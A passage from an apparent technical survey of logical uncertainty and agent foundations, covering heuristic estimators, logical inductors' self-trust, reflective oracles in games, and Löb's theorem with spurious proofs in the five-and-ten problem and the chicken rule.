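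| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 |

Over all primes, the corrections multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 1.6 pairs. The range contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A count that high is a little unlikely under this estimate, but it is no reason to doubt the method.

The same four steps give probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1. One of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and the actual chance in the first row of the table is 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of doubt. The probabilities measure how far the count might differ by chance, but not the risk that someone will notice a connection between the numbers that the argument missed.

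Heuristic estimates for Fermat's last theorem can change slightly or drastically when revised. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the first estimate is a 2.8% chance that a solution exists in positive whole numbers. Checking the case where a is 6 and b is no larger lowers it to 2.3%, and allowing for multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for the spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and correcting for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. For cubes, the first estimate of the probability is 1. But every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small ones, so the probability drops to 0.

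### What a heuristic estimator would have to satisfy

Christiano and colleagues want a program that does for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. They call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity in light of those arguments. It doesn't look for arguments itself. They propose six conditions:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
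- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Unless an argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

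The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more is provable about them, it assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates total 2, although the four products always sum to 1. Another simple candidate goes through a logical circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. On a small circuit with three random input bits, it estimates the chance of an output of 1 as 30/64, when the true chance is 1/4, because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate version tracks chosen correlations, but it can return "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

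In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are computed, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, proving that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and proving all twenty gives the true sum, 78.

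Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. For any smaller set Π′ contained in Π, the first new condition, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before seeing the first digit, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average, since it should already have made any change it can predict. The second condition, error orthogonality, requires it to estimate that its error on Y is uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or only some of them.

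Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so a program could satisfy them trivially by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning the required value as a special case, without estimating anything well. Checking the conditions properly is also difficult, since G is likely to be a complicated algorithm.

In the same 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues therefore try an external test called accuracy. Over a stated distribution of quantities Y, the average of (Y − estimate)·X should be 0 for each chosen predictor X. Kosoy's optimal estimators, on their own classes of questions, nearly satisfy this for every fast predictor. But even with a few predictors, accuracy can be hard to achieve. For example, computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of several correlated normal variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting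 the solutions to a logical puzzle. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but Christiano and colleagues leave the general case open.

### Track record or structure

Christiano and colleagues observed in 2022 that a logical inductor would not at first revise its probability in response to the calculation about twin primes, though it would learn to give such arguments weight after many of them had predicted well. Kosoy's estimator for made-up questions relies on a track record even more explicitly, since it picks whichever program scored best on the batch.

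A heuristic argument instead bases its estimate on the sentence's content, which helps most where no record could exist. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. To estimate the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros, we can treat the output bits as independent fair coins and different inputs as independent of each other. Each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs then succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Sampling could not produce this estimate, because it would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials even to distinguish a success rate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

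The structure of a sentence doesn't explain why anyone should presume independence, and the failure for cubes shows that the presumption can mislead. Christiano and colleagues compare themselves to an inductor that has seen this style of reasoning work, and they want to work out what such an inductor has learned. Their case therefore depends a good deal on track record. The record supports the general rule of presuming independence, and the structure of the sentence then supports the estimate for a single conjecture, which logical induction leaves open.

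### Arguments chosen to mislead

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse. In the square-root example, someone who wants a high answer could prove only that the digit for √101 is 5 and the digit for √104 is 9. The estimate would rise from 90 to 95, although the true sum is 78. The estimator receives the arguments but no information about how they were chosen. Demski's announcer similarly moved a reasoner's beliefs by choosing which theorems to reveal.

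Ignoring order and repetition prevents the simplest tricks, such as making the same point twice, but an advocate can still mislead by omitting facts. The critic can supply the missing digits, and with all twenty the estimate is exact, but most interesting quantities have no such short list of relevant facts.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask that an estimate resist additional arguments only where a serious revision would be surprising. For the twin prime count, some formal version of the usual argument should keep the estimate close to the usual value, whatever other arguments an adversary adds. They propose testing candidate estimators on many such examples, with some kept private so that nobody can build in the answers. How much an estimate may move depends on the case. Small arguments about SHA-256 can easily shift a probability by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but a shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major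 discovery in code-breaking.

It is difficult to allow good corrections without allowing every correction. One model treats the primes as a random set that contains each n with probability 1/ln n. Suppose an arguer may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. This makes the correction for evenness legitimate, but Christiano and colleagues note that the arguer can then reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property. They also describe cases in which selectively chosen arguments keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable value in any finite time.

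## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Unlike the facts considered so far, facts about a reasoner's own probabilities depend on what the reasoner believes. A logical inductor is a program, so PA can describe its prices like the output of any other program. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ on day 100 is below 50 cents".

χ is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so no exact price for it can be right if the traders know that price. If they know that it is 40 cents, χ is true, and a share that costs 40 cents is certain to pay $1. If they know that it is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the share is worthless. Prices that express certainty are wrong too, because χ is true at a price of $0 and false at a price of $1.

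*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes a conflict between the laws of probability and a principle of introspection. The principle requires a reasoner who gives a sentence a probability below one half to assign probability 1 to the fact that they do so, and likewise for a probability of at least one half. The conflict arises for a sentence equivalent to "the reasoner's probability for this sentence is below one half". If the probability is below one half, introspection and the laws of probability together require it to be 1, and if it is at least one half, they require it to be 0. According to Campbell-Moore, Michael Caie used this conflict in 2013 to argue against requiring beliefs to obey the laws of probability.

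Logicians can block sentences that refer to their own probabilities by sorting a language into levels, so that a sentence can mention only the probabilities of sentences on lower levels. Campbell-Moore objects that this also blocks ordinary statements about everything a person believes. In her example, a candidate for prime minister declares little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. If he wins, his remark was about itself, though he didn't know it. The restriction isn't available for a logical inductor, because the probabilities it assigns are facts of arithmetic, which its language can already express.

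### A probability predicate that is almost exact

By Tarski's theorem, an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that a probability predicate can come much closer. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proved that a coherent distribution P can satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ, including sentences about P, and all rational numbers a and b:

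If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So the reasoner is certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two such bounds. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates this with a sentence G that amounts to "you give this sentence a probability below 30%":

1. If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 0.3. That is what G states, so P(G) would be 1.
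2. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and P(G) would be 0.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the principle leaves open whether it lies below 0.3. The reasoner can therefore give "below 0.3" a probability of 0.3.

The proof that such a P exists maps each coherent distribution to the set of coherent distributions that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about the original distribution. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that send each point to a set of points, guarantees that some distribution belongs to its own set, but it gives no way to compute that distribution.

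Because the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is inexact, it can be certain of a false sentence about them. Let H be the sentence "my probability is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and P(H) would be 1. So P(H) is 1, and H is false. The reasoner is also certain that P(H) is above 0.9, 0.99 and every other such bound, but no ordinary number is below 1 and above all of those bounds. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses H to prove that any such P gives probability 0 to the worlds that contain only the ordinary natural numbers. In the worlds the reasoner considers possible, P(H) falls short of 1 by 1/N, where N is larger than every ordinary number. P also fails Gaifman's condition badly, as Campbell-Moore points out, because the reasoner is certain that P(H) is below 1 − 1/n for some n but gives this probability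 0 for each particular n.

The reasoner also cannot believe its own reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must give probability 0 to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle. Repeating the reasoning above inside the language shows that this claim implies P(H) is 1, which makes H false. Since the reasoner is certain of H, it must reject the claim. This ended a hope that a reasoner might start with some confidence in its own reflection principle and gain more by conditioning on it.

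Theories of truth face a similar choice. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) sorts them into two families. One gives up the rule that any sentence labelled true holds, and the other gives up the rule that every provable sentence is true. The 2013 predicate resembles the first family, since it gives probability 1 to every theorem but also to the false sentence H. Campbell-Moore instead assigns some sentences only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. She also restates introspection using a truth predicate. Her version is consistent and can satisfy a suitable form of Gaifman's condition, but a range of 0 to 1 gives a bettor no guidance on the paradoxical sentences.

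### Prices that settle on the threshold

For each day n, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a paradoxical sentence χₙ about a logical inductor's prices, equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Each χₙ is either true or false, because the price on a given day is an exact rational number that a computer can find. Their paradox resistance theorem is that the price Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8 as n grows. For any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price likewise tends to the threshold.

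The proof again uses a trader. If the price on day n is 70 cents, χₙ is true, and the trader can buy a share and gain 30 cents once the deductive process has confirmed the price. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false, and the trader can sell a share and gain 90 cents. The trader would become rich if the price stayed away from 80 cents on infinitely many days.

The same trader should buy at 79.9999 cents and sell at 80 cents, but its orders must vary continuously with prices. They cannot jump from buying to selling, so the trader orders almost nothing when the price is very close to 80 cents. Traders can determine the price to within a small margin, but the truth of χₙ depends on where the price falls inside that margin. It can even depend on which of several acceptable prices MarketMaker tries first.

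The traders still constrain how often the price is on each side of the threshold. Recurring unbiasedness implies that the fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. If the price were below the threshold 95% of the time from some day on, a trader could buy a little every day and profit. So 80 cents is a fair price for a share in χₙ, even though anyone who runs the inductor's program through day n can find out whether χₙ is true.

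Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to have less than 80% confidence in this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. As you become more confident that the claim is true, you have reason to lower your confidence, and as you come to doubt the claim, you have reason to raise it. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a value above or below 80%.

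For sentences in general, the introspection theorem describes how well an inductor knows its own current prices. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write out in polynomial time, bounds aₙ and bₙ, and margins δₙ that shrink to 0. The bounds may depend continuously on the prices, and a program must be able to write out the margins in polynomial time too. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

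- If the price of φₙ on day n lies between the bounds by more than δₙ, the inductor prices "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" above 1 − εₙ on that day.
- If the price lies outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the inductor prices that statement below εₙ.

For example, with bounds of 60 and 70 cents and a margin of 1 cent, an inductor whose price is 65 cents eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that its price lies within the bounds. At 69.5 cents, which is within the margin, the theorem guarantees nothing. The margin may shrink as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, but it never reaches 0. The 2013 predicate excludes only the exact boundary, so it is sharper, but it is uncomputable. The inductor is computable, and its uncertainty is about a price that is an ordinary number. As usual, the theorem gives no bound on how long the errors take to become small.

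### Trusting later prices

In ordinary probability theory, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of a suspect's guilt should be convinced already. Her present probability is the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A logical inductor has a similar property, although its probabilities change with further computation as well as new proofs.

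The inductor's expected value on day n for an uncertain number X between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices that day for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". If those prices on day 4 are 100, 90, 60 and 10 cents, the expected value is 0.65. Now let X be the price of φₙ on some later day f(n), such as day 2n or day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the day-n price of φₙ and the day-n expected value of X tends to 0. So the inductor does not keep pricing sentences at 60 cents while its expected value for their later price is 70 cents.

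The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, on the supposition that the later price of φ will be above p, the inductor now gives φ a probability of at least p. Suppose φ costs 20 cents today. On the supposition that it will later cost more than 95 cents, the inductor still considers it at least 95% likely. (It must then consider such a rise at most about 21% likely, because 0.95 × 0.21 is about 0.20.)

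The exact theorem blurs the supposition. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in between if the price is in between. Then

expected value of (w if φₙ is true, 0 otherwise) ≥ p × expected value of w,

up to an error that tends to 0. If the expected value of w is itself close to 0, the error can swamp both sides, so the theorem promises little about later prices that the inductor considers very unlikely.

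A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be "my price on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the later price is 50 cents or more, then φₙ is false, and the inductor gives it probability 0 rather than one half, as a good reasoner should. But if it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φₙ a probability of about one half. It can therefore trust its later prices in general without trusting them about a sentence built to make them wrong.

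A proof system cannot have the corresponding kind of trust in itself, because Gödel's and Löb's theorems keep Peano arithmetic from proving "if φ has a proof, then φ" for every sentence φ. Yudkowsky explains that if a program that rewrites its own code accepts a new version only after proving that the new version's proofs are sound, each version has to use a weaker proof system than the last. For a logical inductor, the statement becomes "if φ will have a price above p, then φ is at least p likely". Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new statement allows small errors, blurs the threshold and holds only in the long run.

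This trust relates an inductor's earlier prices to its later ones and doesn't show that either set is right. If PA proved a false sentence about numbers, the price of that sentence would rise to $1, and the inductor would have expected this. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor over PA comes to believe that other consistent theories yield no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length. These include set theory, which proves that PA is consistent. They concede that a program could match this by assuming every theory consistent until it found a contradiction. Unlike that program, the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories on time if another program can list them quickly, however long the shortest contradictions are.

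### Oracles that answer at random

Two programs that reason about each other raise the same problem as a program that reasons about itself. In the game of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict it, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too. If each tries to predict the other's choice by running the other's code, neither finishes.

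Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolve this with an imaginary device that any program may consult. A program that consults the oracle may also toss coins. The oracle receives a program M and a rational number p, where M always ends up printing 0 or 1, and compares p with the probability that M prints 1:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0.
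- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

M may consult the same oracle. Consider a program that queries the oracle about its own output with p = 0.8 and prints the opposite of the answer. If the program printed 1 more than 80% of the time, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always print 0. If it printed 1 less than 80% of the time, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always print 1. The only consistent solution is that the oracle answers 1 with probability 20% and the program prints 1 with probability 80%. Fallenstein and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

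A program can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. It first describes a test program E, which works out the payoff with each action put in place of its own output. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. E then prints 1 with probability

(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1)/2.

E prints 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The program queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half, and takes the action the oracle's answer indicates. The program never runs its opponent, so it cannot fall into a loop.

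In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability t if it plays heads and 1 − t if it plays tails, so its test program prints 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. By the same calculation, the second player's test program prints 1 with probability 1 − s.

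1. Suppose t is above one half. The oracle tells the first player to play heads, so s = 1. The second player's test then prints 1 with probability 0, so the oracle tells it to play tails, and t = 0. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose t is below one half. Then s = 0, so the second player's test always prints 1, and t = 1. This is a contradiction too.
3. So t is one half. If s were above one half, t would be 0, and if s were below it, t would be 1. So s is also one half.

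Both players choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer consistently only by randomizing, and not from coin tosses in the programs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium can arise from some reflective oracle.

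The second half of that result means that the outcome can depend largely on an unexplained choice of oracle. If the game is changed so that both players win when their choices match, the test programs now print 1 with probabilities t and s, and three solutions are consistent: both play heads, both play tails, or both choose evenly at random. The players' code is the same in each case, and only the choice of oracle determines which one occurs.

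### Agents that predict themselves

The oracle also allows a universal predictor to have hypotheses about worlds that contain it. Solomonoff's predictor uses every computable hypothesis, but it is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a predictor like it. Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a version whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and this version is itself one of those programs.

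In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents that assign probabilities to whole "universes", which include the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. Each agent predicts its own actions along with what it will observe. The method therefore uses probabilities for an agent's own acts, which some decision theorists deny that an agent can properly have.

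Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is among the hypotheses the agent considers possible, a condition called a grain of truth. They also prove that several such agents eventually play close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behaviour is the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others.

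The correlation can change what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein and colleagues' players defect even against an exact copy, because they treat the copy's action as fixed when they consider changing their own. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, and may cooperate for that reason. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because convergence applies only to what the agents actually observe, and their beliefs about actions they never take can stay wrong.

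Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent that starts with Solomonoff's preference for short programs always expects some correlation between its own behaviour and its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. The correlation therefore does not have to be added separately. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to prove that their universal agents have a grain of truth.

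No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose a program P could. Let D be a program that takes the oracle query about itself with p = 1/2 and works through P's possible coin tosses until it finds an answer that P gives with at least 40% probability. D then prints the opposite answer. D always halts with a fixed output, so a reflective oracle would have to answer with that output every time, but P gives the other answer at least 40% of the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that a computer can approach some reflective oracles, but not all, by successive guesses. It also describes the critical assumption that all the players use the same oracle as hard to justify.

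An agent with a reflective oracle has almost no logical uncertainty. It can learn the parity of any digit of pi with one oracle query, and its remaining uncertainty about other programs comes from the oracle's randomness. A logical inductor does not need an oracle, but it has to learn about its own probabilities slowly and with errors.

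## Spurious proofs in agents that choose by proof

An agent that is unsure what its own program will return could set probabilities aside and act only on what it can prove. Proof looks like a safe guide. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, then it proves no false conditionals. Let A again be the agent program and U the world program, with A able to read the code of both. A proof-based agent follows two steps:

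1. For each action a, search for a proof in PA of "if A() = a, then U() = u", for some payoff u.
2. Once every action has a proved payoff, return the action with the highest one.

In the choice between the five-dollar and the ten-dollar bill, PA proves the real payoffs in a few lines from the code of U, and an agent that finds those proofs takes the ten. But if the agent first finds a proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", it takes the five. Such a proof is spurious. It contains no mistake, but the conditional is true only because the agent found the proof and therefore didn't take the ten.

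One might expect such proofs to be rare accidents. For some agents, Löb's theorem guarantees that they exist.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H has a proof in PA if PA proves H equivalent to □H, the claim that H has a proof in PA. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, has no proof if PA is consistent. Either answer looks possible for H, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 by showing that, for any sentence φ, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Since PA proves H equivalent to □H, it proves □H → H, and therefore proves H.

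The derivation uses the same three facts about □ as the proof of Gödel's second theorem: PA proves □φ whenever it proves φ, □ distributes over →, and PA proves □φ → □□φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. So PA proves L → (□L → φ). Putting a □ in front and distributing it twice gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. PA also proves □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □φ.
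4. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
5. By step 1, □L → φ is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
6. PA then proves □L too, and step 4 gives φ.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. PA cannot express truth, so L refers to provability instead. The argument gets from "φ is provable" to φ by assuming □φ → φ, which PA cannot prove in general.

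If a program acts on proofs, □φ → φ can follow directly from its code. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simple example, in which an agent can drink a cup of coffee or do something disastrous to itself. Its rule is to do the disastrous thing if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, even though the rule looks harmless. Let φ be "the agent does the disastrous thing". The code ensures that if φ has a proof, φ is true, and this can be proved in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the agent finds the proof and does the disastrous thing.

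### Five dollars instead of ten

A comparison that looks sensible can contain the same rule. Consider an agent that takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, meaning a proof that taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y, with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the ten. Assume for now that it finds such a proof whenever one exists. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

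1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent then has a proof that the five is better, so it returns 5.
2. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is true because A() = 10 is false.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, and PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

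Everything PA proves here is true. Because PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, it also proves that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten, and even that it gets a million if it does. The agent never compares these conditionals and stops searching when it finds a proof that favours the five.

### What the argument needs

Step 1 depends on how the agent searches. The agent above takes the five if any proof favours it, whatever else PA proves. An agent that acts on the first complete comparison it finds, in either direction, is different. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the existence of a proof of S doesn't ensure that such an agent reaches it before a proof that favours the ten. This is correct. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, adds that the step cannot hold for every agent, since the same argument would then show that the agent takes the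 ten, and PA would contradict itself. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it evaluates a policy by supposing that its own algorithm follows that policy.)

Benson-Tilsen works out which search orders fail. For each action a, his agent tries a list of possible payoffs in order and assigns the action the first payoff u for which PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest assigned payoff. An oracle tells it whether each proof exists, so only the order of the payoffs matters. Suppose the list for the five begins with 5 and the list for the ten begins with 0.

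1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 10. It then proves every conditional that begins "if A() = 10", including the one with payoff 0. So the agent assigns 0 to the ten.
2. The agent assigns 5 to the five, because PA proves that payoff from the code of U. It therefore takes the five.
3. PA can follow these steps, so it proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five.

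With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, there are nine ways to choose the first entries of the two lists. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the five in two of the nine cases, when the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5 or 10. When both lists begin with 0, it takes the ten, although a spurious proof has led it to assign 0 to the five.

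The argument also relied on an unlimited search, but a real program has to stop somewhere. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following Andrew Critch's 2019 work, states a bounded form of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Here □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of length at most k. If PA proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then for all large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of length at most k. In this case, φ(k) is the sentence S for an agent that stops searching at length k. The first three steps of the five-and-ten argument still apply, so every agent of this kind with a high enough limit takes the five. Critch had assumed that PA can check a proof of length ℓ with a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. The 2026 paper requires only that the length be polynomial in ℓ, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually efficient proof system.

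A low limit can protect the agent, because the spurious proof may be too long for the agent to find. But the designer would have to know that the limit excludes every spurious proof and still allows the legitimate ones.

The remaining premise, that "if" means the material conditional of classical logic, seems to be the real source of the trouble. The designer wanted to know what would happen if the agent took the ten, but the agent tests for something much weaker. One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting the first half or proving the second. The reply was that someone could adjust the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others, and Löb's theorem would then cause trouble for this criterion too.

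The same reader suggested trusting a conditional if its proof uses only the code of U and no facts about A. This works for the two bills, but it may leave out conditionals that the agent needs, because U may contain a disguised copy of A, and recognising the copy requires reasoning about A. Benson-Tilsen gives a similar reason for not replacing A with other programs and proving what they would earn. In his setting this would give the correct payoffs, but it would no longer model an agent that works out what follows from its own choice.

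### A valid proof from someone else

Even if an agent's own search is harmless, a spurious proof may still reach it from outside. Slepnev gave an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), after Benja Fallenstein had pointed out the general danger. The world returns 5 if the agent takes action 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent checks a proof it is given. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. If not, it solves the problem itself.

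Slepnev lets the proof given to the agent A refer to a short program, Q, that generates the proof. A fixed proof P would have to contain statements about how A responds to P, and so would have to be longer than itself. Q searches for a proof of this sentence, X: "if A returns 1 when given Q's output, then U() = 5, and if A returns anything else, then U() is at most 5".

Suppose X has a proof. Q finds one and passes it to A, which confirms that it is valid and returns 1. The world then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because A did return 1. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Although the agent checks every line of the proof, it takes action 1 and loses five dollars.

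The agent's code in this example treats the two actions alike, and the bias comes entirely from what Q looks for. Demski's announcer steered a reasoner by choosing which theorems to reveal. Those theorems did not depend on the reasoner's response, whereas Q's proof is about how the agent responds to the proof itself. Slepnev concludes that an agent of this type cannot rely on an arbitrary source of valid arguments.

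A spurious proof can mislead an agent even if nobody intended it to. Suppose that the world carries out a long computation before returning the payoff of 10. A genuine proof that the action returning 10 is better has to follow that computation, but the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about as long as before. An agent that starts its search with the actions likely to have short proofs might therefore find the spurious one first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same agent might choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

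### Whether the problem belongs to one kind of agent

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* concludes that the result is an artefact because the usual argument confuses "PA proves S" with "the agent finds a proof of S". If the two coincide for an agent because it ignores everything except S, that agent is "doomed to take at most $5", so its failure is not surprising.

A reply in the same discussion argues that the problem isn't specific to any one algorithm. An agent that considers taking the five has to form some view of what would happen if it did, including what reasoning would have led it there and what else would follow. Any method of choice has to handle that, and the five-and-ten problem tests how it does so. The reply concedes that breakdown is not inevitable and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before running the test on it.

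The objection is right that Löb's theorem applies only to agents whose code satisfies its premise, but this is a less convincing reason to dismiss the problem, because Benson-Tilsen's result covers a class of agents. He proves that unless every list begins with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible, some assignment of payoffs to actions will make his agent miss the best available payoff. No other order is therefore safe for a designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance.

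Ordinary uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the difficulty either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious reasoning within that 95%. In their view, uncertainty may give every action a well-defined expected payoff without making those expectations reasonable.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in 2011. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Nesov phrased this as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Others call the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

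In a version that an ordinary computer could run, the agent has two limits on proof length, N and L:

1. For each action a, search all proofs of length up to N for a proof of A() ≠ a. On finding one, return a.
2. For each action a, search all proofs of length up to L for a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest proved payoff.

If PA is consistent, it has no proof of length up to N that rules out any of this agent's actions. If there were such a proof, step 1 would find a proof of A() ≠ a for some action a, and the agent would return a. That run of the program is finite, so PA would also prove A() = a and would therefore be inconsistent.

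This also removes the bad proof about the ten dollars. Suppose L is large enough to include the proof that taking the ten yields 10. If there were also a proof of length up to L that taking the ten yields 0, joining the two would show that A() ≠ 10, because U cannot return both 10 and 0. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. If N is at least that large, step 1 would have found it, but no such proof exists within step 1's limit. Step 2 therefore finds only the real payoffs, and the agent takes the ten.

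Once the agent has returned 10, PA can still prove A() = 10 by tracing the completed run, and hence A() ≠ 5. But every proof of A() ≠ 5 is longer than N, because the agent would have found any shorter one and taken the five.

### The version with a halting oracle

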